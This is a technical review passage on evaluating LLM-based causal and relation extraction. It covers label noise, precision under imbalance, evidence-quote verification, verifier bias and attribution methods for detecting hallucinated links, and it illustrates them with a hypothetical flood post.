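Before training, the model was hardly better than a program that always answers yes, which would have a precision of 18%. After training, about seven in ten of the links it reported were still wrong, and it had lost 800 true links.

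Precision stays low because non-causal pairs outnumber causal ones by almost five to one, so even a moderate false positive rate produces more false links than true ones. For four out of five predicted links to be correct, the model would need to find the same true links with a false positive rate of about 4% instead of 37%. Precision is even lower when causal pairs are rarer. In Causal-TimeBank, another collection of news reports, only 298 of the 7,656 test pairs are causal, and the same calculation gives a precision of 4% before training and 7% after.

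These figures assume that the labels are right, which is doubtful for causal links because annotators often disagree about them. If 30% of the 5,500 links scored as false were real but missed by the annotators, the trained model's precision would be 50%.

Precision also depends on which non-causal pairs the researchers include. In Hao and colleagues' main test on Causal-TimeBank, their method's precision was at most 13.8%. Its precision was 84.3% under an older procedure, which shortens long passages and creates non-causal pairs by matching events at random. Random pairs are probably much easier, because a model can reject a link between a flood and a chess tournament without reading the passage. A high score on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model would reject the outage link on Mill Road.

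### Labels that the sentence does not support

In EventStoryLine, people read the text and marked the links. This is slow, so larger datasets often use distant supervision, in which a program produces the labels by matching text with a database of known facts. The program labels a sentence as expressing a fact if the sentence mentions the things the fact is about, but such sentences often don't express the fact.

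Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2026), in *AutoOntic*, checked how often sentences fail to support their labelled relations in part of Text2KGBench, a benchmark for turning sentences into relations. The sentences come from Wikipedia and the labels from Wikidata, a public database linked to it. GPT-5.1 read each sentence on its own and judged whether it supported the labelled relation. It rejected 48.8% of the relations, ranging from 13.6% for sentences about space to 69.4% for those about culture.

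One rejected label pairs a sentence beginning "The series depicted the Great Migration of African Americans" with the relation (Jacob Lawrence, ethnic group, African Americans). Lawrence painted the series, but the sentence doesn't name him. According to Chepurova and colleagues, the matching program required only the relation's object, here "African Americans", to appear in a sentence from the article about the subject. The program replaced pronouns for the subject with the name, but this sentence has no pronoun to replace, and the benchmark supplies the sentence without the article's title.

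An extractor can still be scored correct on such a relation if the model identifies the paintings and supplies the artist from its training. Chepurova and colleagues ran two models, neither of which was given the reference relations. The table shows how many of those relations each model returned.

| | Supported by the sentence | Not supported | All relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Next-80B** | 68.9% | 20.6% | 45.4% |
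| **gpt-oss-120b** | 69.9% | 19.7% | about 45% |

Recall on the supported relations was more than three times the 20% on unsupported ones, which Chepurova and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-5.1's judgements reflect a real difference between the two groups. But with 3,705 supported and 3,527 unsupported relations, these recall figures imply that about 22% of the Qwen answers the benchmark marked correct were relations that the sentence didn't support.

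Some of these answers may not have come from memory. GPT-5.1 also judged which extracted relations matched the answer key, and model judges make mistakes. If 30% of the relations it labelled unsupported were actually supported, and Qwen found those at its usual rate of 69%, those errors alone would produce the 20.6%. The true share that came from prior knowledge is probably lower than the published figure.

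Requiring a passage to name both parties to a relation does not ensure that it supports the relation. Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *EMERGE*, matched changes in Wikidata with newly written Wikipedia passages, using the links in each passage to identify the people and places it mentions. They then had a large Llama model check every match. For relations that had ended, such as a marriage or a coaching job, the model classified only 46% of the matches as supported, though most of the passages mentioned both parties. One passage names the journalist Jim Lehrer and Washington, D.C., but does not state that he lived there. *EMERGE* keeps the rejected matches in the dataset but excludes them from the scores.

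### How faulty labels reward prior knowledge

In Chepurova and colleagues' test, the sentences support only 51% of the relations in the answer key. An extractor that found all of the supported relations and no others would therefore have a recall of 51%. One that missed a fifth of the supported relations but supplied half of the unsupported ones from memory would have a recall of 65%, so a developer choosing between them by this score would pick the one that finds fewer supported relations. Training a model on these labels could do more damage, because it would teach the model to supply facts that the sentence lacks.

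Precision would not necessarily expose the second extractor, since the facts it recalls from memory match the answer key and are scored as correct. Many benchmarks of this kind don't report precision anyway, because an answer key drawn from a database lists only some of the relations in a text, and an extra relation may be valid. About 80% of the relations that the two models extracted had no match in the key, and Chepurova and colleagues rightly don't call them all errors. Zaporojets and colleagues also use only measures based on recall, for the same reason. But inventing relations doesn't lower an extractor's score on these measures.

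Causal labels could go wrong in the same way. If a program used a list of known storm effects to label every post that mentions both a cause and its effect, it would label the Mill Road post with (flooding, power outage). A model would then score a point for adding that link, as it can with an expert reference graph.

Chepurova and colleagues' remedy doesn't require new labels. They check each reference relation against its sentence and calculate recall on the supported ones only, which raised Qwen's recall from 45.4% to 68.9%. The unsupported relations are worth keeping as a separate test, since any that an extractor returns may come from prior knowledge.

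### Rules for implied relations

Any such check needs a rule about how much a reader may infer. Chepurova and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to use only the sentence and no outside knowledge, but let it accept relations the sentence implied. Zaporojets and colleagues were less strict and told human annotators to use common knowledge of the world. If a sentence places Renault's headquarters in a suburb of Paris, their annotators should accept that the headquarters are in France. A rule against outside knowledge would probably exclude this relation, because the sentence doesn't mention France.

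Even under the looser guidelines, annotators who read that David Bronkie and Eva Bronkie founded a candle business together should not conclude that they are brother and sister, since a shared surname isn't reliable evidence. This restriction is close to the Text Analysis Conference's rule on background knowledge.

The choice of scoring rule can change an extractor's error rate a good deal. One passage in *EMERGE* says that Abraham H. Albertson completed his education after a war and graduated from the Columbia School of Architecture in 1895. The matching program paired it with five relations from Wikidata. The table shows how an extractor that returned all five would score against Wikidata, against the Llama model's answers under Zaporojets and colleagues' prompt, and under the Linguistic Data Consortium's rule that every reasonable interpretation must include the relation. That rule was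 applied by hand in the last column.

| Albertson's relation | In the database | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied at Columbia's architecture school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worked as an architect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was a US citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Has papers at the University of Washington | Yes | No | No |
| **Error rate** | **0%** | **40%** | **60%** |

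The disputed relation is Albertson's occupation. The Llama model accepted it because he had graduated from a school of architecture, but some architecture graduates do other work. The passage would not have misled anyone if he had become a builder, so the strict answer seems better here. A stricter rule, requiring the passage to state the relation outright, would also exclude "is a human" and raise the error rate to 80%.

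Rules for causes can differ even more. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines one event as the cause of another only if it starts no later, is a precondition for the other event and will inevitably result in it. Taken literally, this would rule out the Philadelphia example, because very few suspended workers come back with a gun. The paper's method is less strict than its definition, because it has a model estimate how likely each condition is and combines the estimates into a score.

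For the Mill Road post, an extractor's error rate on the same output depends on which links count as correct. Suppose it returns five links: the creek flooded the road, the flooded road trapped the residents, the flooded road turned the ambulance back, the creek turned the ambulance back, and the flood cut the power. If only links marked by words such as "because" count, three of the five are wrong, an error rate of 60%. If implied links also count, two are wrong (40%), and if indirect links count too, only the power cut link is wrong (20%). Under Zeng and colleagues' definition, all five are wrong (100%), since a burst creek doesn't inevitably flood a road.

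Detailed guidelines may help annotators agree. Two people labelled 500 of Zaporojets and colleagues' cases and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but both annotators were among the paper's authors and presumably knew the rules well. Many of the cases also concerned jobs, places and marriages, which are easier to judge than causes. An agency that labels its own posts should decide how to treat the ambulance and the power cut before labelling starts, and publish the rule with the score.

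## Checking a relation against a quoted passage

A score on labelled data measures an extractor's average performance, but a coordinator who finds (flooding, power outage) in a database needs to know whether the source supports that particular link. Developers can make this easier to check by having the extractor return an evidence span, the passage it gives as support, with every relation. A person or program then has to read only a few sentences of the source.

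### From quotation to verdict

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The extractor returns a relation and a passage copied from the source.
2. A program searches the source for the passage and rejects the relation if it can't find it.
3. A verifier, which may be a model or a person, judges whether the passage supports the relation. For a causal link, the passage has to mention the cause and the effect, connect them causally, and give the connection the right direction.

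Suppose an extractor returns three links for the Mill Road post and quotes the whole post as evidence for each.

| | (creek overflow, flooded road) | (flooded road, ambulance turned back) | (flooding, power outage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The quotation is in the post** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **It mentions the cause** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **It mentions the effect** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **It connects them causally** | Yes, with "because" | Yes, by implication | No |
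| **The direction is right** | Yes | Yes | No link to judge |

The outage link fails only on the causal connection. Its quotation is genuine and names both events, but the "because" in it connects the creek to the road. A program that checked only for the two events and a causal word in the same passage would approve the link.

A genuine quotation can also mislead by leaving something out. If the resident had added "Lights were off before the creek came up", an extractor could still quote only the sentences before it. The verifier should therefore also see the text around the quotation.

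### Matching the quotation

An exact search is too strict for many documents, because it rejects a quotation over a changed hyphen or line break. Developers often use fuzzy matching instead, which scores the similarity of two strings and accepts any score above a threshold. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fuzzy matching in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* to check relations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted from 2,000 climate-science papers. The table shows the share of quotations that failed at each of three thresholds.

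| Similarity required | All quotations | Excluding tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Most of the quotes the matching program couldn't find were not invented. Gemini read the original PDF, while the program searched a text version made by other software, and tables and figures often appeared differently in the two. In ordinary prose, Gemini nearly always quoted something close to the source.

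An approximate match between a quotation and its source may not be enough to confirm a causal relation. Removing "not" from "The flood did not cause the power cut" reverses its meaning, but the two sentences are still 94% alike on a common similarity score based on the number of characters added or deleted. In a longer passage, the score would be even higher. A program could catch such changes by listing every word that differs between the quotation and the source, and by flagging negations, numbers and names.

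Acharya and colleagues also instructed the extractor to replace pronouns in the evidence with full names. This makes a quotation easier to read on its own, but it adds the extractor's interpretation to the evidence. If a resident writes "It took the power out too", meaning the wind, the extractor might quote this as "The flood took the power out too". The altered sentence would probably pass a fuzzy match, and the verifier would then receive a clear causal statement that the resident never made.

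Matching works better when the item has a standard form. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) extracts legal issues from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments. A program converts every legal reference in the judgment and in the model's output to a standard identifier, then deletes any reference in the output that isn't in the judgment. Two ways of writing the same law therefore match, but a neighbouring article of that law doesn't. The filter can't detect when the model attaches a real reference to the wrong issue, just as finding "flood" and "power" in a post can't show that one caused the other.

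A developer can also avoid having the model copy text. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, split datasheets for electronic parts into chunks and had GPT-5.4 extract properties from one chunk at a time. Their software recorded which chunk each property came from, so the model could not misquote the source. For posts, a developer could number the sentences and have the extractor return the numbers of those that support each relation.

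### What a successful match leaves untested

A model that rarely invents quotations can still extract many relations that the source doesn't support. In *FIRME*, Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026) extracted relations from about 1,300 calls with investors and 297 company earnings calls. They counted a relation as hallucinated if its quotation was missing from the transcript or if the item named in the relation couldn't be traced to the quotation.

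| | Hallucination rate | Wrong standard name |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor calls**, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| **Investor calls**, GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| **Earnings calls**, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| **Earnings calls**, GPT-5.4-mini | 5.9% | 22.2% |

Zhang and colleagues state that these measures don't separately test whether the quotation supports the relation, whether the direction is right, or whether the speaker was for or against something. That matters less for their investor calls, where the relation drawn from the text is that an investor "discussed" a product or topic. An investor who says "I would never buy a bond fund" has discussed bond funds. If the relation were "wants to buy", the same quotation would pass both tests even though the relation would be false. The outage link on Mill Road would also pass both tests.

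The last column covers a later step, where the model replaces the speaker's wording with a standard name so that mentions of the same thing can be counted together. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the wrong name to more than a fifth of the items from earnings calls. A disaster database needs a similar step to turn "no lights" into "power outage". A verifier that runs before this step will miss any error the step introduces, so the final check should use the relation exactly as the database will store it.

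In the hardware study, Qiao and Dick used a language model to judge whether the source supported each property. They counted a property as unfaithful if its own reference didn't support it, even if another page did. Across 20 datasheets, 98.8% of the properties they extracted passed, compared with 76.1% when GPT-5.4 processed a whole datasheet in one step.

However, the two figures came from different tests. The one-step version had to supply a quotation for each property, and the property failed automatically if the quotation didn't match the datasheet exactly. The chunked version didn't have to quote anything, and the judge could look for support anywhere in the chunk. Some of the 22.7-point difference may therefore come from copying errors rather than unsupported properties. Scoring both versions against the same chunks would remove this doubt.

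### How verifiers decide

An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a passage and a claim, it estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The developer first has to turn the relation into a sentence, such as "Flooding caused the power outage". For the Mill Road post, the right answer is "neither", since the resident neither states nor denies the link.

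Some developers train small models to check the output of larger ones. MiniCheck, an early example from 2024, was trained on synthetic claims and documents, including documents that lacked a sentence the claim depended on. The outage link has a similar problem, because the passage contains everything except the connection.

A prompted language model needs no special training to output "valid" or "invalid" when given the passage, the relation and an instruction. This is cheap because the passages are short. Acharya and colleagues spent about $400 on extraction from their 2,000 papers and about $3 on verifying 27,900 relations with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

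The instruction given to a model has a large effect on whether it judges a relation to be supported. In the climate study, Gemini 2.5 Flash both filtered out unsupported relations and scored the result, with a different prompt for each task. With the scoring prompt, it would have accepted 3,342 (73%) of the 4,573 relations it rejected as a filter. The evidence was the same in both tasks, so most of the rejections depended on the wording of the prompt.

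Both prompts also allowed the use of prior knowledge. The filter could use "domain knowledge" to resolve abbreviations and implicit mentions, and the judge was told to use its own knowledge to fit the items into the paragraph. Climate papers are full of abbreviations, so a verifier without such knowledge would reject many good relations. But neither prompt told the model to use its knowledge only to interpret the words, not to supply the relation. A prompt for causal links should state this limit explicitly, for example by saying that the likelihood of a link is not a reason to approve it.

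### The filter's gains and losses

The climate study reports the effect of each check. The extractor produced 39,964 relations. A schema check reduced these to 28,914, the quotation check to 27,900, and the verifier to 23,327. The judge accepted 94.05% of the original relations and 98.96% of the final ones. Almost all of that improvement came from the verifier. Without the quotation check, 845 more relations would have been kept and the acceptance rate would still have been 98.96%.

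Invented quotations can still do harm. The judge compared each relation with its quoted passage, whether or not the passage was in the paper. An extractor that makes up a quotation will usually make up one that fits the relation, so the judge's score can't show that the quotation was invented. Checking a relation therefore requires both quotation matching, to confirm that the passage is in the source, and verification, to confirm that the passage supports the relation.

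The schema check allows a relation only between certain types of thing, so it also catches some reversed relations, such as one that lists a climate model as part of its own atmosphere component. It rarely catches reversed causal relations because the cause and the effect are usually both events. For these, the verifier has to check the direction from the wording.

The verifier removed 1,231 of the 1,473 relations that the judge scored as unsupported, or 84%. It also removed 3,342 that the judge scored as supported, almost three for every unsupported one. Three annotators with PhDs in related fields labelled 1,000 of the original relations, of which 631 had passed every check. A majority of them accepted 625 of those 631.

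The annotators also accepted 79% of the relations in their sample that the verifier had rejected, though some of those rejections may have been right. In one example, the relation makes CLM4.0 a component of the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0. The quotation says that "the land surface model" has been upgraded to CLM4.0, but it doesn't name FIO-ESM. Acharya and colleagues explain that annotators who had read the surrounding paper accepted the relation, but their procedure was to show annotators only the quoted paragraph and tell them not to infer unstated facts. If the annotators followed the procedure, they must have assumed the connection or known it already.

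The study's main result for the verifier calls for similar caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of annotators on 97.7% of the 1,000 relations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Together, these figures imply that the annotators accepted about 94% of the relations, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them about 94% of the time. Only about 60 relations in the sample were unsupported, and Gemini disagreed with the annotators on 23 relations. If half of those disagreements were wrong approvals, Gemini approved nearly one in five of the unsupported relations.

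The 97.7% figure fits the more lenient judge better and probably doesn't describe the filter. In the full run, the filter rejected more than 11% of the original relations. At that rate, it would have rejected over 110 relations in the sample. If people accepted 79% of those, the rejections alone would produce almost 90 disagreements, not 23. Developers should measure a verifier's accuracy with the prompt that does the filtering, and separately report the share of unsupported relations it approves and the share of supported ones it rejects.

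### Grounded, over-general, distorted and hallucinated

A single verdict also doesn't show which part of a relation is wrong. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) took 64 relations that GPT-5 had extracted from 25 articles and checked them by hand against the cited passages. Half the relations came from cases where the finished graph had enough information to confirm a fact from the article, and half from cases where it didn't.

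The researchers judged the subject, relation and object of each triple separately. They called an element grounded if the passage supported it accurately, over-general if it was correct but vaguer than the passage, distorted if it changed the passage's meaning, and hallucinated if it had no basis in the passage.

| | Grounded | Over-general | Distorted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | 57 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
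| **Relation** | 51 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| **Object** | 57 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The relation was the weakest element and accounted for six of the eight distortions. The extractor was better at finding the right things in the text than at describing how they were connected. Of 192 elements, 4 were hallucinated and 23 were over-general or distorted, which supports Abolhasani and colleagues' conclusion that fabrication isn't the main type of failure.

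Scoring each element separately makes the output look better than scoring whole relations. In the outage link, "flooding" and "power outage" are both grounded in the Mill Road post, and only the connection is hallucinated. The link would score two out of three even though it is worthless as a causal claim. In the audit, 86% of the elements were grounded, but 13 of the 64 relations had a faulty connection and up to 14 more could have had a faulty subject or object, so between 20% and 42% of the relations had at least one fault.

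Those rates don't apply to the whole graph, because the researchers drew half of the sample from failures, which made up only about 9% of the cases. The categories are still useful for disaster posts because each needs a different repair. A developer can fix an over-general link, such as (storm, transport problem), by asking for more specific terms. A distorted link, such as one that turns "may have caused" into "caused", needs a field for uncertainty. A hallucinated link should be removed.

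### When the verifier expects the same link

The main objection to automatic verification is that the verifier may approve a true relation that the passage doesn't state. Models trained on similar text have similar priors, so the verifier would miss the relations it is supposed to catch.

Suppose an extractor adds an unsupported link between a storm and an outage to 100 posts, and a verifier wrongly approves 10% of unsupported relations on average. If the verifier's mistakes were unrelated to the extractor's, it would approve about 10 of the 100 links. If it mostly made mistakes on plausible links about storms, it could approve nearly all 100 with the same average accuracy on a mixed test.

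Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) provide some direct evidence in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. They used two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, a large public database, after deleting some of the facts. In one existing method, a language model, here the small Qwen2.5-7B, fills the gaps with links generated from its own knowledge. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages for each link and had the same model help decide which links the passages supported. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model from another company, then judged the approved links under a stricter prompt.

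| | Links generated from memory | Approved by the verification procedure | Supported according to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder questions** | 507 | 54 | 6 |
| **Easier questions** | 370 | 85 | 3 |

The procedure rejected most of the links, but the stricter judge found support for only 9 of the 139 that the procedure approved. For more than 80% of the approved links in each set, the researchers found no supporting passage. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen prompt didn't exclude the model's own knowledge and that they didn't measure how much this knowledge influenced the verdicts. Its influence is a natural explanation for approvals without a supporting passage, though a small model may also misread the text it is given.

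The scoring rule also contributed. It gave 65% of the weight to Qwen's verdict and 35% to the number of articles that mentioned both names, and it approved a link that scored at least 0.5. An "uncertain" verdict counted as 0.6, which added 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 to the score. A link could therefore pass on an uncertain verdict if its two names appeared together often enough. This rule would work badly for storm reports. Hundreds of posts mention flooding and power cuts together, so the link between them would get the full 0.35 for those mentions and pass with 0.74 even if the verdict was uncertain.

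TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) warn in *TRIAGE* that judges often come from the same model family as the system they score and may favour its output, so using a different model as verifier seems an obvious precaution. Kang and colleagues report such a bias in Qwen, which was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3 towards the links that their own method had admitted. But Qwen was not lenient towards the older method's links, which it had also generated. A simpler explanation is that the links admitted by their method had already passed a check by Qwen, so Qwen was likely to approve them again.

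Using a different model as the verifier therefore helps catch mistakes specific to one model, but probably helps less with expectations that most models share. Human verifiers can also be misled by their expectations, as the annotators' verdict on FIO-ESM suggests.

A developer can measure the problem by pairing the same relation with an unrelated quotation. If the verifier still approves (flooding, power outage) when the quotation is about a school fundraiser, its verdict doesn't depend on the passage. As with extractors, comparing approval rates for plausible and implausible links that the post doesn't support would show how much plausibility affects the verdict.

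### Hiding the events from the verifier

Masking names stopped models from recalling celebrities' jobs in Wang and Song's experiment, and it can also be used before verification. As with extractors, it hides which storm the passage describes but leaves the general expectation that storms cause outages, so a verifier could still accept the outage link.

A verifier allows a stronger mask than an extractor does, because the two events are already known. Software can replace both of them in the quotation and then ask whether A caused B:

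> Mill Road is [A] because the creek burst its banks, so nobody can drive out of the trailer park. Ambulance had to turn back. No [B] on the east side either.

Nothing in this version suggests that A caused B, and the verifier can't use background knowledge about floods and electricity. When the passage states a link explicitly, the words "because" and "so" remain and show which event is the cause.

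The ambulance link also fails under this mask, because a reader has to know that A is deep water and B is a vehicle turning back. Masking the events therefore separates explicit links from all the others, but it can't separate a fair inference from an unsupported guess. It would work best for sorting links before review. Links that the verifier approves with and without the mask could go straight into the database, and links that it approves only without the mask could go to a person. In the Mill Road example, that person would review the ambulance and outage links, the two that need judgement.

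### True links without a passage

A link with no supporting passage may still be true. In the Freebase study, the deleted facts served as an answer key, so Kang and colleagues could look for evidence for links they knew to be correct. They searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for any that mentioned both names, and had a model judge whether those articles supported the link. Depending on the method and the questions, 76% to 96% of the correct links had no supporting article.

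Many of the articles that mentioned both names were irrelevant. The link between the English language and Cyprus, for example, matched only a text about King James II of Cyprus. In one test set, 4% of the correct links and 4% of the incorrect ones had support, so finding a supporting passage there did not help distinguish true links from false ones. Of the links that the researchers' own method rejected, 24% in one set and 50% in another were correct.

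These percentages don't predict how many good links an extractor would lose. The researchers took links from a database and from a model's guesses, then searched for texts that supported them. An extractor starts with a text, so its supported links have a passage by definition. The search also required a single article to contain the whole relation, which excluded evidence spread over several. The need to record truth and support separately does apply to extractors.

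Extraction has a similar problem when the support is spread over several sentences. If the extractor quotes only "Ambulance had to turn back", a strict verifier will reject the link to the flooded road, although the whole post supports it. The FIO-ESM relation may have failed for the same reason, if an earlier sentence in the paper named the model. Letting the extractor return several spans, and showing the verifier the sentences before each one (or the whole post, since posts are short), would recover many of these links.

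A verifier that requires an explicit statement would reject every link that the text only implies, although such links were common in Ding and colleagues' Reddit posts. Official reports tend to state causes explicitly, while residents tend to imply them, so the verifier would remove more of what people on the spot had observed than of what officials had reported.

Losing a link does more harm when no other source repeats it. In a storm, for example, one resident's post may be the only evidence of a blocked drain. In the Freebase study, more than nine in ten correct answers didn't depend on any unsupported link, usually because the graph contained another route to the answer. Acharya and colleagues suggest that later papers can often supply a fact missed in an earlier one. Yet only 11% of the distinct links between items in their graph came from two or more papers, so wrongly rejecting one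 of the others would usually have removed it for good.

An agency can keep such a link without presenting it as established. The climate pipeline stores the verdict of every check with each relation, and a disaster database could do the same. It could mark each link as stated, implied or unsupported and keep the quotation beside it. A coordinator deciding where to send pumps could then look only at stated links, while an analyst searching for overlooked drains could include the implied ones and read the posts.

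## Measuring the text's influence inside the model

A verifier compares a relation with a passage after extraction, so its result can't show whether the passage affected the extractor's output. Researchers therefore also measure influence, which is how much a model's output or internal signals depend on the source text.

### Log-odds with and without the text

A tester can ask the model whether one event caused another, and record the probability of "yes" with the post in the prompt and without it. The change is easiest to compare across links in log-odds:

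> Odds = probability of yes ÷ probability of no

> Influence = log(odds with the text) − log(odds without the text)

This example uses two links with invented probabilities. The first is between the flood and the power cut in the Mill Road post. The second comes from a resident who writes, "Somebody's trampoline blew into the transformer and took our power out".

| | Without the post | With the post | Odds ratio | Influence |
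|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(flooding, power outage)** | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| **(trampoline, power outage)** | 0.05 | 0.70 | 44 | 3.8 |

For the flood link, the odds rise from 0.88 ÷ 0.12 = 7.3 to 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5, so the post multiplies them by only about 1.6. The trampoline post multiplies the odds of its link by about 44.

High confidence alone does not show that the text supports a link. A program that kept only links with a probability above 0.9 would keep the flood link, which nobody stated, and drop the trampoline link, which a resident stated. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a way to catch values invented to fill a form, using a second prompt to list the values that stand out in the document. If only the field-filling prompt returns a value, the system lowers its confidence in that value, however probable the model rated it.

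The main limit of the log-odds comparison is that the log-odds of a familiar link may change very little even when the text states the link. Suppose a resident writes "The flood took our power out". The model already gave the link a probability of 0.88, so the post might raise it only to 0.95, an odds ratio of 2.6. That is hard to tell apart from the 1.6 for the Mill Road post, so a small shift doesn't prove that the text fails to support the link.

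An ideal reasoner would not have this problem. By Bayes' theorem, its odds ratio would be:

> Probability of the post if the link is true ÷ probability of the post if the link is false

The resident could have written the Mill Road post whether or not the flood cut the power, so this ratio is close to 1. Few people would write "The flood took our power out" if a tree had brought down the line, so the ratio for that sentence should be large, however familiar the link between floods and power cuts. If the model's probability rose from 0.88 to 0.999, the ratio would be 136. But a tester could rely on that figure only if the model's probabilities were accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and there is little reason to expect that.

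A large shift doesn't prove support either. In ordinary extraction, the prompt doesn't ask about a particular pair of events. Without the Mill Road post, nothing in the input would lead a model to mention the power on the east side, so it might list the outage link 1% of the time. With the post, it might list the link 60% of the time simply because the post mentions a flood and a power cut.

A narrower comparison changes only one fact in the text. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) uses this method to find facts that a summary has left out. It holds the summary fixed, replaces one fact in the source, and compares the average log-probability of the summary's words given each version of the source. A summary that contains the original fact should become less likely after the replacement. For extraction, a tester could hold the trampoline link fixed and change the trampoline in the post to a branch.

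An average over the whole output can obscure how much the source influenced the effect slot. *TIAO* (2026) describes a measure that hides random source words and calculates the change for each output word, which would let a tester examine the effect slot separately.

An early information-theoretic test scored the passage rather than the model's answer. Goswami, Bhat and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Relation Extraction from Language Models using Constrained Cloze Completion*, wrote each relation as a template, such as "Stephen Curry was drafted by" followed by a blank. They then measured how strongly the template's words are associated with those in the passage, using pointwise mutual information:

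> PMI(x, y) = log[probability of x and y close together ÷ (probability of x × probability of y)]

For each template word, RE-Flex took the highest value for any word in the passage, then averaged these values. It estimated the values from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. It rejected passages that scored well below the average for the relation, assuming that most of the passages express it. The Mill Road post would probably pass for "Flooding caused a power outage" because "creek", "water" and "power" all match. The score can detect a passage on the wrong topic, but not a missing connection between two events.

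### Deleting sentences and measuring the effect

Comparing outputs with and without the whole text doesn't show which part of it mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, addressed this by deleting sentences:

1. Delete a random set of sentences, and calculate the probability that the model would still give its original answer.
2. Repeat this at least 32 times with different sets.
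3. Fit an equation that predicts the log-odds of the answer from the sentences that remain. The coefficient of each sentence is its influence score.

The fitting method pushes most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences. If a model answers from memory, no sentence should get a high score.

The scores can still mislead a reader who treats them as evidence. Suppose an extractor returns (flooding, power outage) for the Mill Road post, with these probabilities, invented for illustration. The table omits the ambulance sentence because it has no effect.

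| Sentences kept | Probability of the outage link |
|---|---|
| Flooded road and power cut | 0.60 |
| Flooded road only | 0.02 |
| Power cut only | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

A plain linear fit to the log-odds gives the flood sentence a score of about 2.0 and the power sentence about 3.0. Both scores correctly measure influence, since removing either sentence makes the link nearly disappear. But neither sentence connects the flood to the power cut. The model added that connection itself when the post mentioned both events.

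Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds what caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. The two can come apart in either direction:

| | The text supports the link | The text does not support the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Large influence** | A resident blames a trampoline for the power cut | A post mentions a flood and a power cut, and the model connects them |
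| **Small influence** | A resident blames the flood, as the model expected | A post asks for prayers, and the model adds (heavy rain, flooding) |

Repetition can also hide influence. If two residents report the same blocked drain, deleting one post may change nothing, because the other still contains the claim. Random deletions sometimes remove both, but a linear equation can't represent that either post alone is enough.

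Influence scores are more useful for choosing what to verify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced each of its answers and asked it whether those sentences showed that the answer was correct. On two sets of questions, the model judged its answers better with these sentences than with the whole text. In the hurricane experiment, the models received posts in batches of 20, so deleting whole posts could show which ones a link depended on. A person could then read two or three posts instead of 20.

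### Attention and stored knowledge

Running a model 32 times for every statement is slow, so other methods use signals the model produces anyway. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result at each word separately. Researchers often treat the heads as carrying information from the source to the output, and the feed-forward networks as the main store of prior knowledge. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) describes these networks as linking common phrases and topics to likely next words, which could be how a model comes to complete "flooding caused" with "power outage".

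A simple signal is where the heads look as the model writes. *Lookback Lens* (2024) calculates a ratio for every head:

> Lookback ratio = average attention to the source ÷ (average attention to the source + average attention to the words already generated)

A small classifier combines the ratios to predict whether a stretch of output is hallucinated. As *LEMON* (2026) summarises it, the method assumes that a word is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attended mainly to its own earlier output while producing it.

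Some attention heads are much more informative than others. In the 2024 deletion experiments, averaging attention over all heads worked nearly as well as deletion for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore used the effects of deletions to learn a weight for each head. Training took about 64,000 model runs, but scoring a new output afterward took less than half the time of one run and gave results comparable to deletion. Weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the target task, which suggests that general weights might also work for disaster posts.

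A model can attend to the right words without finding a connection between them. An extractor has to attend to "water" and "power" to copy them into a pair, whether or not the post links them. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) reports a similar problem in LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. Strengthening its attention to the picture helped it with objects, but did not consistently improve its descriptions of how they were related.

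*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies attention heads that copy information from the input to the output. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured such copying by comparing each output word with the source words that each head attended to most. They combined this with a measure of how much each feed-forward network changed the model's prediction of the next word. When Llama-2-7B hallucinated, 1,006 of its 1,024 heads used the source less than in faithful answers, and its later feed-forward networks changed the predictions more.

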